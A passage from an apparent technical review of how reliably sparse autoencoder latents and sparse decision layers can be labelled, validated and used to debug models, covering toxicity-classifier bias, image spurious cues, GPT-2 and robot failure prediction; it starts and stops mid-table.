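| Weak | 6 | 3 |
| None | 976 | 30 |

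The latent is active on 24 comments, and 20 of them are insults, so its precision is 20/24, or 83 per cent. There are 50 insults in total, so its sensitivity is 20/50, or 40 per cent. A dashboard of the strongest examples would show only the first row. Sampling every level of activation reveals the loss of precision, but even reading every active example would not reveal the 30 missed insults.

Looking for missed cases at random is slow when only 3 in 100 inactive comments are insults. Writing test inputs is quicker. The developer could write insults without swear words, which should activate the latent, and friendly comments with swear words, which should not. If the opposite happens, "swearing" would be a better label. Photographs can be used to test image components in the same way, and they also protect against manipulated feature visualisations.

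Labels are often only moderately accurate when tested on more than the strongest examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled about 33,000 latents from each of two SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model. They gave a language model each label with 200 passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to identify those that did. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8.

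These scores combine errors in the label with failures of the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without a label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 short passages that activated a latent and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. For a latent that responded to "watermelon", for example, the new passages were also about watermelons. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it.

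They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Most latents did well. But among 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2 per cent) on at most a fifth. The new passages seem to have been fair tests. Annotators who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it.

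Poor sensitivity is therefore uncommon among latents with good labels, but the true rate may well be higher because the study excluded about four-fifths of the latents it sampled. These were too rare or did not respond reliably to short passages. Some of the failures may also come from labels that are too broad, where the latent responds to a narrower pattern than people can recognise in 15 examples. A developer who relied on such a label would still miss cases.

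Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One reason is absorption, described earlier, in which a latent for "short" fires instead of the one for words starting with S.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another reason for low sensitivity in SAEs that keep only the k largest latents. They measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the latents active on the original stayed active. In GPT-2, common latents nearly always did. For rarer latents, sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.59 as they increased the SAE's width and k together. When they varied the two separately, width made almost no difference, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rarer latents from 0.65 to 0.50. When the wording changes, other latents easily displace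 those just above the cutoff. Of the activations closest to the cutoff, 94 per cent disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it.

Tian and colleagues had found the opposite trend: sensitivity was slightly higher in SAEs with more active latents. This is probably because they started mainly from each latent's strongest passages, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the additional weak ones that occur when more latents are active. Either way, developers should be wary of conclusions that depend on a weak activation, since rewording the text may remove it.

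### Random networks and random directions

Even an accurate label may not reflect anything the model has learned. A developer can check this by applying the same labelling procedure to an untrained network and seeing whether the labels score worse.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several random versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with noise that had the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. A third was the model before training. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated that latent. In the largest model, the scores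 for the trained and random versions largely overlapped.

The labels for the random networks made some sense. A random network still represents each token by the same vector every time it occurs, and later layers probably preserve enough of that consistency for an SAE to find, say, a latent for the word "bank". When the researchers gave the trained model fresh noise at every token instead of a consistent vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

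In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that responds to a single word is therefore poor evidence of learning, even if its label scores well, and one that responds to insults in many different words is much better evidence.

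Earlier comparisons were more favorable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because individual concepts appear only rarely in language, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork is not necessarily rare.

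*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the language model. The table compares one kind of SAE for Gemma-2-2B with the three partly random versions described earlier. The sorting score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing gives 0.50. For the editing score, the researchers copied latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say people there speak French.

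| SAE | Variance explained | Sorting | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sorting score barely changed. This SAE has over 70,000 latents, so the best one will separate two groups of texts fairly well by chance. A developer who has searched all the latents for the one that best matches a concept should compare it with the best latent from a random SAE, not a typical one.

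Labels also seemed unaffected, with an average score of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with nearly frozen directions. But the nearly frozen SAE is a questionable stand-in for a random one, because training could still move its directions much closer to meaningful ones. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could do so and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

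Labels also depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in this version it was fully trained. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents had labels that scored above 0.7, so label scores do fall when the part of the SAE they measure is random. Full training also gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons across two models, better sorting in 21 and better editing in 20. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs. That criticism applies better to sorting than to labels.

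The paper's experiment with artificial data is more worrying for debugging. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with some concepts thousands of times more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The result suggests that an SAE can score well overall but have no latent for the rare pattern behind a fault, although real concepts, unlike these, are not independent of one another.

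### Training the SAE again

SAE training starts from random weights. If a latent reflects something in the model, training from a different start should produce it again. Researchers usually count a latent as reproduced if the new SAE has a latent whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7.

By this standard, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30 per cent of them. For Pythia-160M SAEs with 33,000 latents, the figure was 42 per cent. A latent can have a good label and still be missing from another SAE. One latent's label, about definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91, but the latent's counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to something else.

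Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, differing only in their random start. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The overlap is probably higher than in Llama because these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller proportion of their latents.

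Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction and predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, and GPT-5 could classify latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy. A developer can therefore use the labels to make a reasonable guess about stability before training again.

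An unstable latent may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, taken together, the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, positions on a map can be described by how far north and east they are, or by how far north-east and south-east. Either pair of directions covers the whole map, and neither is more correct. Someone who names one unstable latent may therefore be naming an arbitrary direction within a region that the model does use.

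The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2.2 per cent of its latents closely matched one in the reference. The proportion rose to 16.9 per cent with 25 million tokens and 28.9 per cent with 50 million. It was higher for an older type of SAE with an L1 penalty, rising from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent over the same range. Each type had only one reference SAE, so these figures don't measure how closely two fully trained SAEs would match.

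Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, one latent was labeled as medical topics such as cancer and the other as mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility explicitly whenever a conclusion depends on individual latents.

A latent may also disappear when the SAE has a different width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Many of them reduced the reconstruction error, which meant they supplied something the smaller SAE lacked. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Many others increased the error because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented.

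A larger SAE fills gaps in the list, but it also merges concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

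Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so they leave out much of what the original latents represent. Still, the researchers found no SAE width that gives a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts, and they advise trying several widths.

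Retraining an SAE doesn't change the model's own units, so none of this applies to them. This is another reason to inspect them first.

### Switching the component off

A latent can match a concept almost perfectly, yet ablating it can have no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) measured how often this happens in a toy model with eight dimensions and 32 known concepts, 22 of which the model learned to represent. For each of those 22, Bal looked for a latent whose direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the concept's. In a degraded SAE, all 22 had a match, but 17 of the matched latents (77 per cent) were causally inert. They were never active when the concept was present, so ablating them changed nothing. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 (9 per cent) were inert.

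These percentages come from a tiny artificial model and do not estimate the rate in real ones. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, where only 7 of 83 concepts matched a latent. One of those seven latents was inert, but the sample is too small to conclude much.

The toy model does show how such a failure can happen. It sometimes represents two concepts by opposite directions, as in the earlier example of two concepts that share one unit. A latent in these SAEs can't be negative, so one that is active for the first concept stays at zero for the second. Steering along the negative of its direction still produces the second concept. A developer who tested the latent only by steering might therefore use it to detect the second concept, but it would never activate for that concept. In the degraded SAE, competition for the k places kept additional latents inactive.

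Tests on real language models have been more encouraging, at least for latents that promote particular words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two Gemma-2 models to find latents that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the latents qualified, though the exact share depends on thresholds they chose partly by inspection.

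They then ablated 100 of these latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the score of each latent's most promoted token changed. For each one, they also ablated a control latent that was active at the same position with a matching size but did not promote a coherent group of tokens. Ablating the original latent had a larger effect than ablating its control in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

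This control is worth copying because any large enough disturbance to the activations may change the output somewhat. But the experiment used the input that activated each latent most strongly, so weaker activations may matter less. Many latents that did not qualify may have other roles, such as influencing which earlier tokens the model attends to. A label based on activating text could be correct for such a latent but omit its main effect on the model.

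### Whether the effects of several latents add up

Most explanations name several latents, and the effect of ablating them together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is 0 without latents A and B, 2 with only one of them, and 2.5 with both. Starting with both active, ablating either one lowers the preference by 0.5, but ablating both lowers it by 2.5 rather than 1. The units that promote vowel words after "an" compensated for one another in the same way.

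Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed 384 random combinations of them and recorded the model's response. They used 256 of the combinations to fit a formula and the other 128 to test it. The simplest formula was

response ≈ constant + sum of the effects of the latents that remain

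and a second version added a term for each pair of remaining latents. Over 18 settings, covering three models and six tasks, the simple formula did very well. The correlation between its ranking of the unseen combinations and their true ranking averaged 0.978. Adding pairs improved the ranking in every setting and raised the average to 0.996. Interactions mattered much more when the researchers combined steering directions on difficult exam questions. There, the correlation was only 0.587 with the simple formula and 0.779 with pairs.

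As a control, the researchers mixed the 16 latents' contributions into 16 random blends with the same total, then removed combinations of the blends instead. The simple formula fitted the real latents better than the blends in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left about 2 per cent of the variation unexplained with real latents and 12 per cent with blends. Real latents therefore divide the activations in a way that makes their effects easier to predict, which is better evidence for SAEs than a high label score.

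However, a formula that works well on average can be badly wrong about the intervention a developer plans to make. In the example with A and B, the best additive formula explains 85 per cent of the variation across the four possible combinations, yet the developer who added up the effects of the separate ablations expected less than half of the true drop. If a fix requires removing several latents, the developer needs to test removing them all together.

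### What to conclude from a good-looking component

Without any of these checks, a clear dashboard shows only that the inputs that activate a component most strongly have something in common. That is a good reason to investigate the component, but not to say that the model "has a latent for insults", which implies that the latent responds to insults in general and that the model uses it.

Someone who only wants to find insults in a dataset can stop after measuring a latent's precision and sensitivity on that data. They don't need to know whether the latent would appear in another SAE or whether the model uses it. If the latent misses too many insults, a small classifier trained on all the activations may work better.

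A claim that the model has learned a concept needs more support. The component should respond to the concept in varied wording, and do so better than the best-matching component from a random network or a random SAE. If it is a latent, it should also reappear after retraining. A latent that doesn't reappear may still be useful if ablating it has a clear effect, but it would be unwise to assume its label names a concept the model has learned.

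To claim that the concept influences the model's decisions, the developer must ablate the component on the relevant inputs and compare the result with a matched control. A small effect doesn't rule out influence, because other components may compensate, so the developer should ablate likely substitutes at the same time.

If a component passes all four checks, its label is justified for the kinds of input the developer tested. The component may have another role on other kinds of input, and other components may represent the same concept. None of these studies ran all four checks on the same latents, so we don't know what proportion would pass.

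## Finding the cues behind a model's predictions and errors

A component with a well-tested label helps with debugging only if it leads a developer to something wrong with the model. Wong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of sparse and dense models for debugging. Their two decision layers receive the same 2,048 units and differ only in the weights they assign, so if people learn more from the sparse layer, it must be because of which units it relies on and how few there are.

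### Guessing the model's choice from five units

In the simulation task from the first section, people saw five of the units that a layer used for an unnamed class and tried to pick which of three photographs the model would score highest. Random guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. People did little better than that with the dense layer, but much better with the sparse one.

The network was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained to resist deliberately misleading images, because the feature visualisations of such networks are easier to recognise. Its sparse layer used 39 units per class on average. The researchers chose 100 classes and made ten tasks per class for each layer, 2,000 in all. Five online workers did each task, and the most popular answer counted, with each vote weighted by the worker's confidence. One photograph came from the very top of the model's ranking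 for the class and the other two from lower down. The top photograph did not always show an object of that class, so there were two kinds of task:

| What the right photograph showed | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| An object of the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Something else | 30.6% | 57.3% |
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |

The second row is closer to debugging because in those tasks the model gave its highest score to a photograph of the wrong thing. Someone who guessed the class from the visualisations and then looked for a photograph of it would do badly, but people with the sparse layer were still right more than half the time.

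However, the way the researchers sampled the five units favoured the sparse layer. For both layers, they picked five at random from the units whose weight was more than 5 per cent of the largest weight for the class. In the sparse layer, at most about 39 units could qualify, so people saw at least an eighth of them. The appendix doesn't give the number for the dense layer, but if its weights follow a bell curve, about 900 of the 2,048 units would qualify. People could learn very little about a score from five of those, however readable they were.

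The experiment therefore shows that a small random sample can represent the sparse layer but not the dense one. People might still learn something from the dense layer, since they would start with the largest weights instead of choosing at random. In a network of this type, the dense layer's top ten units alone gave 29.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 45.8 per cent for the sparse layer's top ten. Showing people the top five from each layer would probably have narrowed the gap between the layers without closing it.

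The researchers also withheld the class name so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about quills or snorkels. A developer knows the name, which would probably help more than any five pictures on tasks in the first row. The units are more useful when what the model has learned about a class differs from the developer's understanding of it.

### A bias that changed direction

The toxicity classifiers are the closest case to real debugging. Toxic-BERT is a language model that classifies Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic. Researchers already knew that it treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, but measuring this had required comments labeled with the groups they mentioned. Debiased-BERT is a version trained to reduce this bias.

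Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse decision layer to Toxic-BERT and made a word cloud for each of the layer's most important units. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27 per cent of the clouds for units that counted towards toxicity, compared with only 7.5 per cent of the clouds for the dense layer's ten highest-weighted units. A developer who read only those ten clouds could easily have missed this known bias.

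In Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity. But with a sparse layer, they made up 43 per cent of the word clouds for units that counted as evidence against toxicity. The training seemed to have reversed the bias instead of removing it, so that mentioning a religion made a comment look harmless.

The researchers checked this reversal with the "christianity" test mentioned earlier. They added the word to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version had classified correctly, and it then classified 74.4 per cent of them as non-toxic. The original Debiased-BERT, with its dense layer, classified 62.2 per cent of the same altered comments as non-toxic.

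This last figure matters because people could download and use the original model, and the fault very probably did not come from refitting its decision layer. A person can therefore find a fault in a dense model by reading a sparse copy of it, even when the dense layer's top units hardly show the fault.

The size of the effect is less certain. In all three examples in the paper, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the 0.5 threshold, and fell by 0.03 to 0.06. If these are typical, the added word changes the classification of borderline comments but would not change that of a flagrantly abusive one. The paper gives no figure for a neutral word such as "furniture", which might also have changed some of the classifications. It also doesn't report how many of the comments the dense model classified as toxic before the change, so the 62.2 per cent may include some that it had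 already misclassified.

The researchers also knew what kind of word to look for. A developer who distrusted the debiased model could have tested it by adding group names to comments, without inspecting any units. The word clouds were useful because they made the reversal visible to someone who expected the old bias or none, but finding that reversal is easier than finding a cue that nobody suspects.

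### Naming the cues in photographs

Photographs have no words to count, so Wong and colleagues asked people to describe what activates each unit. They looked for units with a substantial weight for two different classes, and showed people three strongly activating photographs from each class. Photographs from only one class can leave the cause unclear, because pictures of baseball players, for example, may all contain grass, gloves, caps and a fence. If the photographs from the second class all have a fence but no gloves or caps, the fence is the likely cause.

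They made 1,000 such pairs of classes for each layer of a standard ResNet-50. In one task, workers saw marimbas and ice lollies. The workers said whether all six photographs shared a prominent pattern and described it in a few words. For each class, they also judged whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. The researchers counted patterns in the surroundings as spurious cues.

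Workers found a common pattern in 20 per cent more cases with the sparse layer, but they judged a smaller fraction of those patterns to be spurious. The sparse layer may rely less on backgrounds, which would be good for the model but would give a developer fewer faults to find. The definition of "spurious" is also narrow, because it excludes patterns that are part of the object. Workers most often named patterns in the colour and shape of objects. A model that recognises an object by its usual colour will fail on one painted differently, but this definition would not count its reliance on colour as spurious.

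The researchers tested some of the cues by editing photographs from other classes. Workers had linked chain-link fences to the class "ballplayer" and water to "snorkel", so the researchers marked a region of each photograph by hand and blended in a fence or water from pictures on the web. They report that this consistently changed the sparse model's prediction to the expected class, but changed the dense model's prediction only in some cases. They give no rates for either model, so the evidence that the dense model has these faults is weaker than in the toxicity case.

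### Flipping a verdict and explaining an error

A developer can also investigate why a model gave a particular answer by making a counterfactual, a slightly changed input that gets a different answer. For the sentiment classifier, Wong and colleagues generated counterfactuals automatically from the word clouds. Each unit has one cloud of words that raise its activation and another of words that lower it. The program finds a word in the sentence that supports the current prediction through one of these units, then replaces it with a random word from that unit's opposite cloud. In one example, changing "likable" to "irritating" lowered the score for positive sentiment from 0.73 to 0.34.

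These replacements changed the model's prediction 73.1 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2 per cent with the dense one. The sparse layer's word clouds are therefore a better guide to what changes the model's output. This tests the explanation rather than the model, because a good sentiment classifier should change its prediction when "likable" becomes "irritating". The test also lacks an obvious baseline: inserting a random word from an ordinary list of negative words.

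For mistakes on ImageNet, the researchers looked for a single unit to blame. They compared how much each unit contributed to the wrong class and to the right one:

excess for the wrong class = activation × (weight for the wrong class − weight for the right class)

Suppose a unit has an activation of 2, a weight of 0.5 for the wrong class and a weight of 0.1 for the right one. It adds 1.0 to the wrong class's score and 0.2 to the right one's, an excess of 0.8. If the wrong class leads by 0.6, setting the unit to zero puts the right class ahead by 0.2, and the right class wins unless a third class now scores higher than both.

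According to the main text, setting the unit with the largest excess to zero corrected over 30 per cent of the sparse model's errors. In the network used in the human study, which was resistant to misleading images, it corrected 26 per cent, or 5,673 photographs. This locates the cause of those errors within the decision layer, but the method can't correct new ones, because choosing the unit requires knowing the right answer. The paper gives no corresponding figure for the dense layer.

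The researchers then asked whether people could see why the unit had been active. They sampled 1,330 of the 5,673 photographs and showed each one to workers with visualisations of two units but no class names. One unit was the strongest support for the right class, and the other was either the unit to blame or a random one.

| Second unit | Matches the photograph | Matches better than the right class's unit |
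|---|---|---|
| The unit to blame | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| A random unit | 16.6% | 10.6% |

So in most of these cases, people looking at the photograph could see the pattern that misled the model. In one error the pattern was "red tips", and the researchers suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips. This recommendation is specific and easy to carry out, and people could not have made it from a list of errors alone.

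The random unit is a weak control, though, because most units are barely active on any given photograph and would seldom match it. Almost any strongly active unit might have matched about as often as the one that caused the error. To show that people can identify the cause, the experiment would need to compare that unit with one that was just as active but did not cause the error. The experiment also covered only errors that depended on a single unit, which left out roughly three-quarters of all errors.

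The sparse layer can also explain some repeated errors. The more units two classes share, the more often the model confuses them. For "pier" and "suspension bridge", the confusion rate was 16 per cent in one direction and 24 per cent in the other. A developer can list the units the two classes share and look for training photographs that would help the model tell the classes apart.

### Ranking thousands of latents

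A developer can look at every unit when there are a few dozen per class, but the SAE for the news classifier has 6,144 latents, too many to read. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool called SAEfarer that sorts the latents by the classifier's error rate on the articles that activate each one. An article counts as activating a latent if at least one of its tokens does.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 8 per cent of all articles, and three latents have these records:

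| Latent | Articles that activate it | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| C | 3,000 | 270 | 9% |

Latent A has the highest error rate, but four articles are too few to mean much, especially when a program has searched thousands of latents for the highest rate. Latent C's error rate is close to the average. Latent B is the one worth examining, because its 200 articles include 60 errors, when about 16 would be normal. SAEfarer shows how often each latent is active next to its error rate and lets users filter the list, so they can avoid latents like A.

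Users can also search for one kind of error. If they select "business" as the predicted label and "science and technology" as the true one, the tool ranks the latents by the share of their articles on which the classifier makes that mistake. They can leave either label open, for example to find every article that the classifier wrongly labels "business". For each latent, the tool shows example snippets, a table of predicted and true labels, and a chart of how the predictions change with activation strength. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the latent.

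The ranking treats weak and strong activations alike, so it can attach an error rate to the wrong label. One latent's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict in general. Another responds to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. If the errors fall mainly among the weak activations, a label based on the strong ones will misdescribe them.

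Five PhD students who worked on interpretability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and some practice, each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They generally found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good" on the standard scale.

The students' complaints are more informative than the score. The tool showed only a few tokens around each activation, so when a latent had a high error rate, the students often couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. A snippet copied into the test box might not activate the latent as before, because the activation had depended on the rest of the article. Most students wanted to see all the latents active on one text, and some wanted to search by token or find latents that tend to be active together. Not everyone could see how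 to sort by error rate. One student thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs", and some of the latents had no clear meaning.

The pilot measured whether people liked using SAEfarer, not whether they found faults. The researchers gave the students no known fault to find, and no comparison group looked for patterns in the same articles without latents. A good baseline would be to list the words that are unusually common in misclassified articles, which takes minutes and needs no SAE. Kerrigan and colleagues also acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation. A latent may accompany an error because it responds to the subject of the difficult articles, without influencing the classifier's answer.

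### A latent that took the blame

A small study of GPT-2 shows how easily this can happen. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Anna gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Tom". GPT-2 got 239 right. They then compared the activation of each of 24,576 latents on the successes and the failures.

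One latent stood out, with an average activation 56 times higher on failures and an automated label about cryptographic keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences where the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the 255 with other objects, such as a book or a drink. The apparent explanation was that the model had confused door keys with encryption keys, and that this had disrupted its handling of the names.

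The researchers tested the explanation by ablating the latent on those 45 sentences. If it had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. The number of correct answers instead fell from three to two, so the latent alone did not cause the failures. Several latents may have contributed, or the damage may have occurred in an earlier layer.

They also generated four more sets of sentences with different randomly chosen names and objects. In all five sets, GPT-2 failed on at least 75 per cent of the sentences with "the keys", but the suspicious latent was the strongest sign of failure in only one. A developer who had started with another set would have attributed the failures to a different latent with equal confidence.

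The latents also predicted failure no better than the dense activations did. The study measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. The 100 latents most associated with failure or success reached 0.927, and the 768 dense activations reached 0.929. The latents did add a label that pointed to the word "keys", which led the researchers to a real weakness they had not been looking for. But they had used only eight objects, so a table of the failure rate for each would have revealed it immediately.

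Latents that respond to particular words can also be mistaken for signs of a deeper process, such as reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a finding that inserting a few associated words into text that contains no reasoning activates 45 to 90 per cent of the latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text.

### Why a robot fails

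The same problem arises in robot models, where early warning of failure would be valuable. OpenVLA takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements of a robot arm. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks. About half of the attempts succeeded. A failure predictor trained on the dense activations had an AUROC of 0.80, and one trained on 2,048 latents had an AUROC of 0.81.

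A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. The researchers therefore estimated when success had become nearly impossible by letting the model try again from saved moments in failed attempts. Before that point, the predictor using latents scored 0.71 and the one using dense activations scored 0.65, but their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. At the strictest alarm setting they report, the predictor using latents caught a third of the failures in time and raised a false alarm on 14 per cent of successful attempts.

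They then looked for latents that were active when the robot failed. Of the 30 attempts that activated one latent most strongly, 29 failed, across four tasks, and the arm was usually almost motionless near the object it should have picked up. A developer could examine this recurring situation, but the latent may only indicate that the robot is stuck, which anyone watching could see.

For three other latents, 29 of the 30 attempts that activated them most strongly were also failures, but all of these attempts were at one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA succeeded at this task only 12 per cent of the time, so a latent that responded only to the task would have about 26 failures among its top 30. The 29 failures are therefore little evidence that these latents track anything beyond the task. Rogers and colleagues did not test whether changing a latent changed the outcome, and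 they describe the latents as markers of success or failure rather than causes.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, came closer to testing causes. They started with a fixed list of concepts, including states such as "the bowl grasped" and decisions such as "the gripper closing next". They named a latent after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the latent was active, then checked the names on attempts they had not used to choose them. A monitor raises an alarm when the pattern of these latents differs from the pattern in successful attempts. Its score is a weighted sum, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each latent contributed.

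Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the latent for closing is active while the latent for being near the bowl is not, the monitor reports that the model decided to close the gripper too early. A developer would respond differently to this than to an error in locating the bowl.

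For each of 14 kinds of movement in OpenVLA, the researchers steered a single latent. In 12 of them, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent, while steering random latents by the same amount did not have this effect. The latents can therefore control the arm, but as with the city-to-capital units in the first section, this doesn't establish that the model normally depends on them. The researchers also didn't show that a latent named in an alarm had caused that particular failure. To show that, they would need to change the latent during the failing attempt and see the robot succeed.

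In another robot model, π0.5, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991 with named latents and 0.988 with dense activations, a negligible difference, but it produced half as many false alarms with the latents.

### Predicting errors is a different job

In both GPT-2 and the robot models, latents and dense activations predicted failure about equally well. This fits a broader 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which latents did no better on average than dense activations across 113 classification datasets (cited in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*).

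There are exceptions. In the same 2026 paper, a classifier trained to recognise types of reasoning failure scored higher on the sparse activations of transcoders than on dense activations from the same layers. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used the 300 most active SAE latents for each image to predict whether CLIP would misclassify it, and reached an AUROC of 0.814 on ImageNet. A version without an SAE did worse than every version with one. Most of the improvement from the training method came from adjusting the SAE to predict errors, so its latents are no longer a neutral description of CLIP.

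When CLIP made a mistake, latents for class-specific concepts became less active, and latents for ambiguous concepts or visual style became more active. This pattern describes errors in general, so a developer can't tell from it what to change. An error predictor can work very well for choosing which answers a person should review without helping anyone understand the fault. Dense activations usually predict errors about as well as latents do, so latents are worth using for debugging only if their labels help people understand the errors.

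### Faults that nobody has named

In most of these studies, the researchers already had a suspicion, or a list of failures to explain. Developers also need to find faults that they don't suspect and that their test data may not expose. The best way to measure how well people do this is to plant a fault and see whether they find it, because the researchers then know the right answer.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three kinds of cue in the training images of one class: a small tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In X-rays of hands, for instance, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They called a model flawed if, when they added the cue to images from other classes, it assigned more than 85 per cent of them to the class trained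 with the cue. In a sound model, the figure was below 10 per cent.

In a user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. Only some were told in advance about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps of important pixels. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the developer specifies with examples. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

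| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
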